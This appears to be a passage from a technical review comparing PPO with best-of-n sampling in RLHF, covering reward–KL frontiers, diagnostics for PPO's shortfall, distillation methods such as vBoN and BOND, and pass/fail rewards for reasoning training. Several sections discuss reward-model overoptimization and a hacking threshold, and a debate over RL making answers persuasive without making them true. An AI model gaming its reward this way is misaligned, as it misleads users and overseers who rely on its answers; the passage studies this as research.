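PPO does better in some well-known evaluations. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test bed that used language models to simulate human judges, and trained versions of LLaMA 7B with six methods. PPO raised the model's win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, from 44% to 55%, and they call it the most effective training-time method. When they repeated the work with human feedback, the ranking of methods was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

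This result helped establish PPO as the baseline for other methods to beat, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gap. PPO won among training-time methods, a category that excludes best-of-n. The evaluation also compared systems without matching their KL. Best-of-n used n = 1,024, which fixes its KL at about 5.9 nats, while PPO could move as far from the reference policy as its penalty allowed.

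PPO can reach a higher final reward than best-of-n and still have a large gap at equal KL, because a policy that uses KL poorly can make up for it by using more. If rewards are normal with an SD of 1, best-of-1,024 gains about 3.25. A PPO policy that gets only half the optimal gain at its KL would match that at about 21 nats and exceed it at 30 nats.

Amini and colleagues' second experiment has the same limitation. They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100 for best-of-n and a beta of 0.05 for PPO, and repeated PPO's sampling with three random seeds. They scored the summaries with a larger reward model that neither method had optimized against. Best-of-n had the highest reward and win rate at all four sampling temperatures from 0.25 to 1. But they plotted the results against temperature, and nothing in the comparison ensures that PPO's KL was close to best-of-100's 3.6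 nats.

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves with openly available models, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their results support the original findings on overoptimization but do not measure the gap, because they estimated KL differently for best-of-n and PPO.

### How far the results agree

PPO did not match or beat best-of-n in any of the experiments that report KL for both methods. These experiments come from several research groups and cover rewards for length, sentiment, safety, summary quality and general instruction-following.

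The agreement is more convincing because the comparisons favoured PPO in two ways. All the teams except Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the formula for best-of-n's KL, which can only make best-of-n look worse. And PPO, unlike best-of-n with a fixed n, could use more KL on prompts where rewards vary more.

Other features of the experiments put PPO at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues mostly left out the KL penalty, and Amini and colleagues kept a library's default settings in the film-review test. Mudgal and colleagues did vary the settings, but both they and Amini and colleagues were proposing rivals to PPO, and teams have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who tuned PPO most thoroughly and had no rival training method to promote, still found a clear gap.

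Estimates of the gap's size are much less settled. PPO's highest gain was 77% of best-of-n's on safety and 56% on summarization. The summarization figure falls to 49% with the run the paper appears to have plotted, and to 38% with the median run. Task, model and tuning all differ between the two experiments, so the figures can't show which of them matters most. Neither 77% nor 56% can be assumed to be typical of PPO or to apply to another model.

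### Larger models and longer responses

The largest policy whose size the papers give had 7 billion parameters. Today's leading models are generally thought to be far larger, and these experiments don't show whether the gap shrinks with scale. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy used less KL per training step than their smaller policy, but it also had less to gain from optimization, so this doesn't show that it used KL more efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a smaller proportional gap with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the 1-billion-parameter one, but on a different task and with a different reward model.

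A useful test of scale would hold the prompts and the reward model fixed, train PPO on several sizes of the same model family, and tune each size separately. Best-of-n needs only sampling and scoring. The PPO sweep would take much more compute, since the small models needed a dozen or more runs per task and still left doubts about the settings.

The comparison is also harder for long responses. The experiments mostly involved summaries, short reviews and chat replies. Models that reason at length before answering, or carry out tasks over many steps, can produce thousands of tokens per response. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a response of 5,000 tokens has a KL of 100 nats, far more than best-of-n can practically reach. Researchers could then measure only the trained policy's extra KL at equal reward, and only if best-of-n could match that reward with a few thousand samples.

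## Finding out what causes a gap

A PPO policy can fall below the best-of-n curve for reasons other than a poor optimizer. The training code may implement the wrong objective, the network may be unable to represent the tilted optimum, or the policy may have changed its wording in ways that don't affect the reward. Several causes can act at once, and each has its own test. The tests that take the least compute need only samples from the finished policy.

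### Unfinished or noisy training

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the tilted optimum shows that, at the optimum, every response to a prompt has the same penalized reward:

r − β·log(π/π_ref) = β·log Z

This gives a quick check for any run with a KL penalty. The researcher samples a few dozen responses to each of several training prompts from the PPO policy, computes the left-hand side for each response, and takes the SD within each prompt. The SD is zero at the optimum, and near the optimum the policy's KL divergence from it is about half of (SD/β)². With a β of 0.1 and an SD of 0.1, the policy is about 0.5 nats from the optimum and falls short of it by about 0.05 on the objective. If the SD is still shrinking when training ends, the run was too short.

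The check misses responses that the policy no longer produces. Suppose a policy has dropped responses that make up half of the optimum's probability but keeps the rest in the right proportions. Its SD is zero, yet it is 0.69 nats from the optimum. PPO learns only from responses it generates, so longer training may never bring the lost ones back. To find them, the researcher can compute the PPO policy's probabilities for the high-scoring responses in the best-of-n pool. Training should not have made a response much rarer if the optimum makes it more likely.

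Noise in the updates can also cause a gap. PPO estimates each update from a batch of sampled responses, so part of every update is random. Random changes to the weights rarely raise the reward, but they tend to move the policy away from the reference, which adds KL. Quadrupling the batch size halves the random part of each update. If a rerun with larger batches and the same number of updates earns more reward at equal KL, noise caused part of the gap. Extra seeds show how much runs differ, but they can't rule out noise as a cause, because noise can add a similar amount of KL to every run.

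PPO's learned value function may add to the noise. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several algorithms, using three seeds each. On summarization, PPO's win rate against the starting model was 60.7% ± 5.8 points. The margin was ±1.7 points for GRPO and ±1.5 for RLOO, neither of which has a value function. On a helpfulness task, PPO's margin was only ±1.0 points, so the extra noise doesn't appear on every task. Replacing the value function with a group average, while keeping the batch size and everything else fixed, would show how much the value function contributes to a particular gap.

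### A different objective

If the code optimizes something other than the KL-regularized objective, the policy can converge and still miss the tilted optimum. The easiest way to find such an error is to run the same training code on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

The two-answer example from the first section works well. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Different ways of applying the KL penalty lead to different results:

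| KL penalty in the code | Better answer's probability after long training |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio subtracted from the reward (correct) | 73.1% |
| No penalty | approaches 100% |
| Log-ratio added to the loss | approaches 100% |
| k3 estimator added to the loss | 70.7% |

The third row describes the mistake Tang and Munos found in open-source code, where the penalty's gradient averages zero. In the last row, the code penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. With three or more different reward levels, that target lies below the reward–KL frontier, so further training would not close the gap.

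Rescaling can also change the objective. Brown and colleagues note that the PPO code in TRL, a widely used library, normalizes advantages to a standard mean and spread. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, normalization rescales the two together and keeps their balance the same. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, normalization rescales only the reward, so the effective beta changes with the spread of the advantages.

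PPO's clipping is less likely to be the cause of a gap in a run that has converged, because updates then barely change the policy and the clipping limits no longer matter. Clipping therefore affects the intermediate policies in training more than the policy it converges to. The intermediate policies matter most in runs without a KL penalty, because those runs can converge only to a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response.

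### One network for every prompt

Best-of-n uses the reward model to score actual responses to each new prompt, whereas a PPO policy has to rely on what it learned about the reward model from other prompts. For example, the policy may have learned that short summaries usually score higher, and then write a short summary of a post that needed a long one.

The basic test is to measure the gap on the training prompts and on held-out prompts of the same kind. A small gap on the training prompts and a large one on the held-out prompts would mean the policy hasn't generalized. If the gap is equally large on both, the network may be unable to fit many prompts at once. Training PPO on one prompt, then ten, then a hundred would show whether this is the cause. If the policy reaches the frontier with one prompt but falls further below it as prompts are added, it is losing reward because the prompts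 share the same weights.

Amini and colleagues ran a related test in their summarization experiment. They trained on Reddit posts from two relationship forums, then tested on new posts from those forums and from all the others. For most of the trained policies, including PPO, they saw no significant difference between the two groups. Best-of-n had higher rewards than PPO on both, so unfamiliar topics don't seem to explain PPO's lower reward in that experiment. Since both groups consisted of new posts, the test can't show whether PPO would have done better on the posts it trained on.

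### A network that can't represent the optimum

Even for a single prompt, there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the tilted optimum's probabilities. Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote that the usual derivation assumes such a setting exists.

The assumption can fail because recognizing a good response is often easier than writing one. Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for responses whose word count is divisible by seven and 0 for all others. About one in seven reference responses qualifies by chance, so best-of-20 succeeds about 95% of the time without any ability to count. A trained network has to keep count as it writes and plan its last sentence to end on a multiple of seven. Real reward models pose a milder version of this problem. To match the optimum, the network must predict at every token how the reward model would score the possible endings.

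A team can test whether the network is too small by adding layers that initially have no effect on the output. The trainable network grows, but the reference policy and its frontier stay the same, whereas switching to a larger pretrained model would change both. If PPO comes closer to the frontier with the added layers and the same training settings, the original network was probably too small. If the team trained only a small set of added weights, as many do to save memory, training all the weights is a simpler version of the same test.

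### KL that brings no reward

Gao and colleagues warn about wording changes that don't affect the reward. Such changes can add a lot of KL. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with a stock phrase, and after PPO training every response opens with it. That adds log 20, or about 3 nats, of KL. If rewards are normal with an SD of 1, a policy that gains 2 at 2 nats is optimal. With the phrase added, it would still gain 2, but at 5 nats, where the optimal gain is 3.16.

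To measure this drift, sort the responses to each prompt into narrow bands of nearly equal reward. The KL then splits exactly into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the bands + average KL within the bands

The first part of the KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed the share of responses in each reward band, which is the only way to change the reward. The second measures how much it has changed the mix of responses inside each band. The second part is almost zero for both the tilted optimum and best-of-n, because both keep responses with equal rewards in their original proportions. For a PPO policy, nearly all of the second part therefore adds to the KL penalty without raising the reward.

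Suppose the policy in the earlier example, which gains 1.5 at 10 nats, still has normally distributed rewards with an SD of 1. The KL between the bands is then only 1.1 nats, and the other 8.9 nats are drift. A collapse in variety also counts as drift. If the reference policy has 1,000 equally likely ways to give an answer of a certain quality and PPO always uses the same one, that adds 6.9 nats.

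The calculation needs reference responses in every score band that PPO reaches, so it fails for policies that score far above anything in the pool. Looking at individual tokens is cruder but always works. The researcher adds up the KL at each position and finds the words that contribute most, which might be opening phrases, formatting or sign-offs.

A token with a high KL may be useful if it leads to a better response later. Deleting a stock opening and scoring the text again won't show whether the opening helped, because the rest of the response was written with it in place. A better test is to let the reference policy write the opening and the PPO policy write the rest. If the reward stays the same, the KL in the opening was unnecessary.

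### Training the same network to imitate best-of-n

The most informative test is distillation, which here means training the network to produce in one attempt the kind of response that best-of-n selects from n attempts. If the distilled network comes closer to the best-of-n curve than PPO does, some setting of the network's weights gives a better policy than the one PPO found. The part of the gap that distillation closes then can't be explained by the network's limits or by the need to use the same weights for every prompt, because the distilled network has both constraints too.

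A failed distillation proves much less than a successful one. Gui and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training on best-of-n responses, which would reproduce best-of-n exactly with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The model barely improved on the reference policy, but the same network did far better when they trained it another way. The first result therefore came from inefficient learning, not a limit of the network.

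Three distillation methods provide evidence on the gap.

Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment with variational best-of-n (vBoN) is the closest comparison with PPO, because only the reward differed. PPO trained the same GPT-2 network on the sentiment score for the ordinary policies and on a reward based on the logarithm of that score's quantile for the vBoN policies. The vBoN policies made up half of the Pareto front for reward against KL, and the ordinary PPO policies made up a third.

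The network could therefore represent better policies than ordinary PPO found, at least at some KLs. The shares are based on counts of policies, so they don't show how much of the gap vBoN closed. Ordinary PPO also made up a third of the reward front, so it was the best of the trained methods at other KLs.

In the summarization experiment, vBoN clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the trained policy unaltered, so this experiment gives little reason to think vBoN had found a much better policy.

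Errors in the quantile estimates probably explain little of vBoN's remaining distance from best-of-n. Amini and colleagues compared estimates from different numbers of reference responses on 5,000 prompts. Estimates from 250 responses did not differ significantly from those from 600 on any prompt. Training with only 32 responses per prompt still gave competitive results.

**BOND.** Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, distilled best-of-n into Google's Gemma models. Their method avoids a large n by repeating a small one. The best of two responses that are each already the best of two is the best of four, so ten rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024. The practical version of the algorithm works as follows:

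1. Keep an "anchor" policy, which starts as the reference policy and slowly follows the policy in training.
2. For each prompt, draw two responses from the anchor and one from the policy in training.
3. Train the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses.
4. If the policy's own response scores below both of the anchor's, give it a penalty of log 16. Otherwise give it none.
5. Charge the policy for moving away from the anchor, then move the anchor a small step towards the policy.

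The penalty in step 4 substitutes for the log-quantile reward. A response of median quality loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (log 16)/4 = log 2. This matches the log-quantile reward at a quantile of 1/2, which is log(1/2) = −log 2.

On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, this algorithm earned more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, did with any of four KL penalties from 0.001 to 1. Sessa and colleagues didn't run PPO. They cite other work in which REINFORCE outperformed PPO, but that doesn't show how PPO would have done here.

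One of their side experiments gives direct evidence of drift. They compared an anchor that moved a little at every step with one that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps. Both runs gained reward at the same rate, but KL was much lower with the smoothly moving anchor, so the other run's extra KL had brought no reward. In a test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, a stronger penalty for moving away from the anchor also improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

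They also measured how close a distilled policy came to its target. Using T5, an older Google model, to summarize news articles, they tracked the KL divergence between the trained policy and best-of-8 in both directions. Training on a mixture of the two divergences reduced both, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The divergence from the policy to best-of-n is the one that appears in the shortfall identity when best-of-n is taken as the optimum, so it would be useful to measure in any distillation test.

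Gui and colleagues used a method called BoNBoN to train Pythia-2.8B on the best and worst of n responses to each prompt. Theory gives the average amount by which best-of-n raises the logarithm of the ratio between the best response's probability and the worst one's, which is 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the network to match this number and adds a small amount of supervised training on the best response. Without the supervised training, the network can reach the right ratio by making both responses less likely, and in practice it shifted probability to very long responses instead.

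On dialogue and summarization, BoNBoN came closer to best-of-n than DPO and a related method, IPO, did. Gui and colleagues didn't test PPO. In Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment, which did include PPO, BoNBoN policies rarely reached either Pareto front. A distillation method can evidently work well in one setting and poorly in another, so a single failure is weak evidence about what the network can represent.

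### What distillation leaves unexplained

Distillation also changes the objective, because best-of-n is the tilted optimum for the log-quantile reward, not the original reward. The log-quantile reward may be easier to optimize, since it has the same distribution on every prompt when ties are rare, and a few extreme scores can't dominate it. Amini and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. They ran ordinary PPO with a library's default settings, so vBoN's advantage could come partly from a reward that happened to suit those settings better.

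The distilled policies also had more information than PPO. Estimating quantiles requires many reference responses to each training prompt, and these show how good a typical response is. PPO has to learn this through its value function. Giving PPO the average reward of the same reference responses as a baseline would make the comparison fairer.

A cleaner test is to distil the tilted optimum itself, using the same reward and beta as the PPO run. Using the reweighting method from the third section, the researcher draws responses to each prompt from the pool with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β) and trains the network on them. Both policies then have the same objective and differ only in training method. This works only at moderate KL, where the weight is spread over enough responses in the pool. Plain imitation would probably be too inefficient, as it was for Gui and colleagues, so the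 researcher would need to add a method that also learns from the low-scoring responses.

PPO can also start from the distilled network, with the KL penalty still measured from the original reference policy. This is informative when the distilled policy scores higher on the objective than the original PPO run did. If PPO then holds or improves that score, the original run had failed to find a policy that PPO can keep. If the score falls back towards that of the original run, this suggests noise or a faulty objective, since PPO is moving away from a better policy it already had.

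### Changing the optimizer

Another approach keeps the network and the reward and replaces part of PPO. Two recent papers did this, with different results.

Brown and colleagues published KL-regularized Q-learning in August 2025. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next token, instead of adjusting token probabilities directly. In their version, the network's estimate for a token is

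Q = β·log(π/π_ref) + V

where V is the estimated value of the response so far. Training fits Q to the observed rewards by least squares. Because the policy is part of the formula for Q, improving the estimate also improves the policy, and no clipping is necessary.

Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with PPO and the new algorithm on summarization and dialogue, using 75,000 responses per run and a range of KL penalties. The two algorithms gave very similar combinations of reward and KL, even though the default settings came from earlier tuning for PPO. This is some evidence that clipping isn't what limits PPO. However, Brown and colleagues prove that the new algorithm's ideal updates match those of a modified PPO, and both algorithms learned from the same number of their own responses, so the comparison would not reveal a weakness they share. They call the experiments preliminary, and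 without a best-of-n curve it is unclear how far either algorithm was from the frontier.

The other paper, by He and colleagues, appeared in February 2026 and did find an improvement. They argue that PPO's KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy while clipping keeps it near a recent policy, so it can explore only where the two regions overlap. The overlap shrinks as the regions move apart during training. Their alternative, Dual-PPO, includes a KL penalty for each policy in the objective, with weights α and 1−α.

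On a set of 1,000 helpfulness prompts, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | |
| Dual-PPO without clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The table doesn't compare the methods at the same KL, but a graph in the paper shows that both versions of Dual-PPO earned more reward than PPO at a given KL, and that their lead grew as KL increased.

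The improvement is more convincing than the explanation. The version with clipping did slightly better than the one without, so clipping can't have been the main obstacle. The new objective also has the same kind of target as the old one. If every update were exact, each round would produce

π_next ∝ π_ref^α · π_recent^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

Starting from π_ref, the first round gives π_ref·exp(r/β), and later rounds raise the exponent towards r/(αβ). The policy after each round is a tilted optimum of the original problem, and the last one is the optimum for a beta of α·β. Exact training with two penalties therefore can't go beyond the ordinary objective's frontier. The measured improvement must come from how training approximates its target, perhaps because the second penalty makes the updates less noisy. Some of standard PPO's gap in this experiment was therefore avoidable with the same network.

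He and colleagues also built a new algorithm, DAR, on the same idea. It replaces policy gradients with weighted supervised training, and it had higher win rates than PPO and GRPO. But their graph plots reward against KL from a mixture of the reference policy and the recent one, and it can't be compared with a best-of-n curve because that mixture moves along with the policy.

### Three explanations for the gap

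Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that their results point to "a structural limitation of current RL methods". The best argument for this view is that PPO and GRPO estimate advantages differently, yet even the best safety run of each stopped about a quarter below best-of-n. Both algorithms learn only from responses that the current policy generates, and both estimate their updates from noisy samples, so a weakness in either respect would affect them equally. The vBoN results are also consistent with this view, because PPO still fell short of best-of-n when its objective was to reproduce best-of-n.

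But the experiment varied the settings and not the features the two algorithms share, so it doesn't identify the limitation. Dual-PPO is also a policy-gradient method, and it improved on PPO while keeping both features. If there is a structural limit, ordinary PPO probably hadn't reached it in that experiment.

Another view is that tuning matters more than the formal target. If training changes the policy only moderately, many methods that raise the reward and control how fast the policy changes should work. PPO's clipping already controls that speed, so a well-tuned run might not need a KL penalty. PPO's safety results support this view, since the gap between its best and worst runs was larger than the gap between its best run and best-of-n. GRPO's results fit less well, because its safety runs all ended close together and well below the frontier. If better settings exist, they lie outside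 the range the team tried. Dual-PPO's growing lead at higher KLs also suggests that tuning may suffice for small changes to a policy but not for large ones.

Gao and colleagues also draw a third conclusion, that KL is the wrong measure for comparing different methods. Best-of-n always searches close to the reference policy. PPO builds each policy on the previous one, so changes unrelated to the reward can accumulate. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, without KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

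Gui and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average response length at high win rates, but the estimated KL failed to reflect this. If KL can be high when little of importance has changed and low when readers would notice a big difference, a gap at equal KL may be a poor measure of how well a method optimizes. PPO still falls short on an objective that includes a KL penalty, because that objective penalizes all KL, useful or not. The argument is stronger for runs without a penalty, like most of Gao and colleagues', where the objective didn't reward keeping KL low.

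### Experiments that would separate them

Poor tuning is the easiest explanation to test. A team could keep increasing the batch size and retuning the learning rate until the reward at a fixed KL stops improving. If the gap closes, poor tuning caused it. If PPO and GRPO both level off at the same distance below the frontier, and a distilled network of the same size gets closer, there is a much stronger case that the training method is the limitation. The team could then look for the cause by changing the features PPO and GRPO share, one at a time. For example, it could mix high-scoring responses from the best-of-n pool into PPO's batches, correcting for the fact that PPO didn't generate them. If this closes the gap, PPO fell short because it learned only from its own responses.

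Testing Gao and colleagues' explanation requires policies that differ in KL but not in reward. Splitting the KL into reward bands shows how much of it is drift. The next step is to compare the PPO policy with a distilled policy that has the same average reward and a lower KL, on tasks that the reward model doesn't cover, such as factual questions or translation. If the PPO policy does worse on those tasks, the extra KL was harmful. If the two policies perform equally well and their responses are equally varied, the extra KL was harmless and the gap overstates PPO's weakness.

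## When the gap misleads about the quality of the policy

A PPO policy can lie well below the best-of-n curve and still give better answers than a policy on the curve, because the curve shows proxy reward, which can keep rising after the gold reward has started to fall. At high KL, best-of-n needs more samples than anyone can draw, so the estimated gap depends on assumptions about the rewards of responses nobody has sampled. Developers who train models on checkable problems often don't penalize distance from the reference policy, so using more KL to reach the same reward isn't a shortfall under their training objective.

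### When more proxy reward brings less gold reward

In the second section's pool of five responses, for example, best-of-5 has a higher proxy reward than best-of-3 (2.20 against 1.70) but a lower gold reward (0.70 against 0.78). A PPO policy with the KL of best-of-5 and the rewards of best-of-3 would be 0.50 below the curve in proxy reward, but matching best-of-5's rewards would lower its gold reward by 0.08.

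Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward and found that PPO at first had less gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but later reached a higher peak. A developer who stopped each method at its peak gold reward would therefore have preferred PPO, although it used far more KL.

A proxy gap is easiest to interpret if the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward obtained by selection then brings a fixed amount of gold reward:

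Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, closing a proxy gap of 1 adds 0.5 of gold reward. More proxy reward always helps in this model, so the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length.

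The tilted optimum can also over-optimize the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues show that gold reward rises and then collapses as the tilt towards the proxy gets stronger, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for both best-of-n and the tilted optimum, but this is too broad, because the curve can turn more than once if gold reward rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases. Past a peak, a policy closer to the frontier may have lower gold reward.

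### How preference data limits the useful KL

How much KL is worth using depends partly on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit in a simplified model where every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. For a policy with KL divergence K that has learned from M comparisons,

gold gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

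Here p is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts:

- No policy can gain more than σ·√(2K), which is the frontier for normal rewards.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so no policy can expect to do better than picking the best relevant response that appeared in a comparison. The best of 2pM normal draws is on average no more than σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

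Ignoring p and the constants, gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). With 300,000 comparisons, log M becomes the limit once K exceeds 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, or 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, paired them, and used the gold model to label the better response in each pair. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

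For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly worse, while lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √log M was more clearly the best fit. Reweighting the pool towards the tilted optimum gave almost the same results as best-of-n. The pattern also held when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, although log M then fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy.

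Suppose the data limit is 8 nats, σ is 1 and a PPO policy has a KL of 20 nats. If proxy scores are normal with an SD of 1, the proxy frontier at 20 nats is 6.3, but no policy can have a gold gain above 4.0. A policy with a proxy gain of 4 is far below the frontier, but gaining the remaining 2.3 points of proxy reward may not increase its gold reward.

The theory does not give a usable threshold for a particular reward model. It assumes that comparisons give no information about unseen responses, whereas a real reward model generalizes to new text, as it had to on the 128 new prompts. The experiment tested how the peak depends on M, but not whether gold reward levels off at the predicted KL. It also didn't include PPO, but under the theory's assumptions, the bound covers any policy that learns only from the comparisons, including one trained with PPO.

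### Where best-of-n runs out of samples

For large n, best-of-n's KL is about log n − 1, so reaching K nats takes about exp(K + 1) samples. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, 20 nats takes 1.3 billion, and 30 nats takes 2.9 × 10^13. No measured best-of-n curve extends to 30 nats, so researchers who want to report the reward gap for a PPO policy at that KL have to extrapolate.

The usual extension assumes that reward grows with the square root of KL. If the best of 10,000 responses is 3.85 SDs above the mean at a KL of 8.2 nats, this predicts about 7.4 SDs at 30 nats. But the true value depends on responses too rare to appear in the pool. The table compares three reward distributions that are identical up to about 3.7 SDs, which only one response in 10,000 exceeds. The last column is for a PPO policy that gains 3.8 SDs at 30 nats.

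| Upper tail of the rewards | Average best of 10,000 | Average best of 2.9 × 10^13 | PPO's share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, but capped at 4 SDs | 3.79 | 4.0 | 95% |
| Normal | 3.85 | 7.6 | 50% |
| Exponential | 3.86 | 9.4 | 41% |

The three are almost impossible to tell apart from 10,000 samples, but they put PPO anywhere from 5% to 59% below best-of-n.

Published data suggest that the square-root law could predict either too little reward or too much. Gao and colleagues found that their fitted curves underestimated proxy reward when extended to higher KLs. But Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores for all four prompts they examined were skewed towards low scores, which suggests shorter upper tails than a normal distribution has. At 30 nats, it is therefore safer to report the gap as extra KL at equal reward.

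### Whether 30 nats of PPO is like extreme selection

Even with unlimited samples, best-of-n might be a poor guide to how a PPO policy behaves at high KL. Several alignment researchers debated this in the comments on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. davidad argued that selecting among a model's responses preserves the correlations the model learned from human text, such as between sounding well-reasoned and being right, whereas RL breaks them to raise the score. Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty should end at the tilted optimum, which only reweights responses, as best-of-n does.

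Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that RL routinely reaches 30 nats or more, while nobody will ever run best-of-exp(30). He added that such extreme selection wouldn't clearly be safe either. Erik Jenner answered with an example in which the proxy X and the goal Y are normally distributed and positively correlated. Picking the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 will usually give a high Y too, but changing the model's parameters could raise the mean of X without changing Y.

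Adding numbers to Jenner's example shows what the reward–KL graph can detect. Let both variables have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, with a correlation of 0.5:

| Policy | Proxy gain | KL (nats) | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 3.24 | 5.25 | 1.62 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 1.62 |
| Parameter change that raises only the proxy | 3.24 | 7.00 | 0 |
| Parameter change that raises both equally | 3.24 | 7.00 | 3.24 |

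Breaking the correlation takes 1.75 nats more KL than the tilted optimum, so it shows up as a gap. But a change that helps the goal twice as much as selection does takes the same KL. The two changes would be at the same point on the graph, although one is worthless and the other gives the best policy in the table.

The extra KL limits how far gold reward can differ from the tilted optimum's at the same proxy reward. In this example, the difference is at most √(1.5 × extra KL). With 0.1 extra nats, gold reward can differ by at most 0.39, but with 8.9 extra nats, as in the PPO example from the fourth section, it could differ by 3.7. So a small gap is good evidence that a policy has kept the correlation, but a large gap doesn't show whether it has.

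Jenner was unsure what parameter changes RL makes, but suspected it might strengthen whatever produces high ratings but not what produces truth. Another commenter guessed that RL would strengthen both, with only slightly more effect on the part that produces high ratings, and saw no clear difference overall between RL and selection.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave a more detailed example. Suppose a model mixes three components: one makes answers both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. If RL can change only the mixture and the last component is the most persuasive, RL will use that one alone, and the answers will be no truer than chance. Selecting persuasive answers from the original mixture would make them truer on average. Paul Christiano replied that this happens because the model can't raise truth and persuasiveness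 together, and that with a KL penalty, RL and selection can differ this way only if the model has such a limit. Marks, too, doubted that the example explains overoptimization in practice, since best-of-n also overoptimizes.

When the proxy has errors, best-of-n can be a better policy than the tilted optimum. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000. Best-of-100 returns the bad sentence about once in 10,000 tries. The tilted optimum at the same KL, 3.6 nats, returns it about 31% of the time. Its proxy reward is nearly 300 times as high as best-of-100's, but it is clearly the worse policy. A PPO policy that never found the bad sentence would fall far below the true frontier, even though missing that sentence makes it a better policy.

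The graph of gold against proxy reward is the closest thing to a test. Buck cited it as evidence that the two methods are similar, but doubted that it reveals much about the long term. PPO's slow start fits Jenner's worry, but its higher peak doesn't, so the graph gives no general reason to prefer selection.

### The exact yardstick for pass/fail rewards

Many recent models learn to reason by solving maths or programming problems whose answers a program can check. With such a pass/fail reward, the least KL needed to raise the success rate on a problem from p to s is exact:

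least KL = s·log(s/p) + (1−s)·log((1−s)/(1−p))

| Reference success rate | Least KL for 95% success | Least KL for 100% success | n for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 nats | 0.69 nats | 5 |
| 10% | 1.99 nats | 2.30 nats | 29 |
| 1% | 4.18 nats | 4.61 nats | 299 |
| 0.01% | 8.55 nats | 9.21 nats | about 30,000 |

The frontier ends at a KL of log(1/p), so no extrapolation is necessary here. The policy at that end is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the tilted optimum approaches this policy as beta goes to zero, and that it is the always-correct policy closest to the reference in KL.

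With no KL penalty, every policy that is always correct scores equally well, whether it has memorized a single solution to each problem or keeps the full variety of solutions. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source system for training reasoning models, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. If a DAPO policy solves the problem in the table's second row every time at a KL of 40 nats, its KL is 37.7 nats higher than necessary, but the policy has not fallen short of its objective.

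### How much KL reasoning training uses

Most of the change from RL can be in the first few words of a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared models token by token before and after RL in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. The KL between the models' next-token distributions peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, RL raised the probability of an opening cue, a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65. If we count only whether a response has the cue, the KL between the two models is 0.68 nats.

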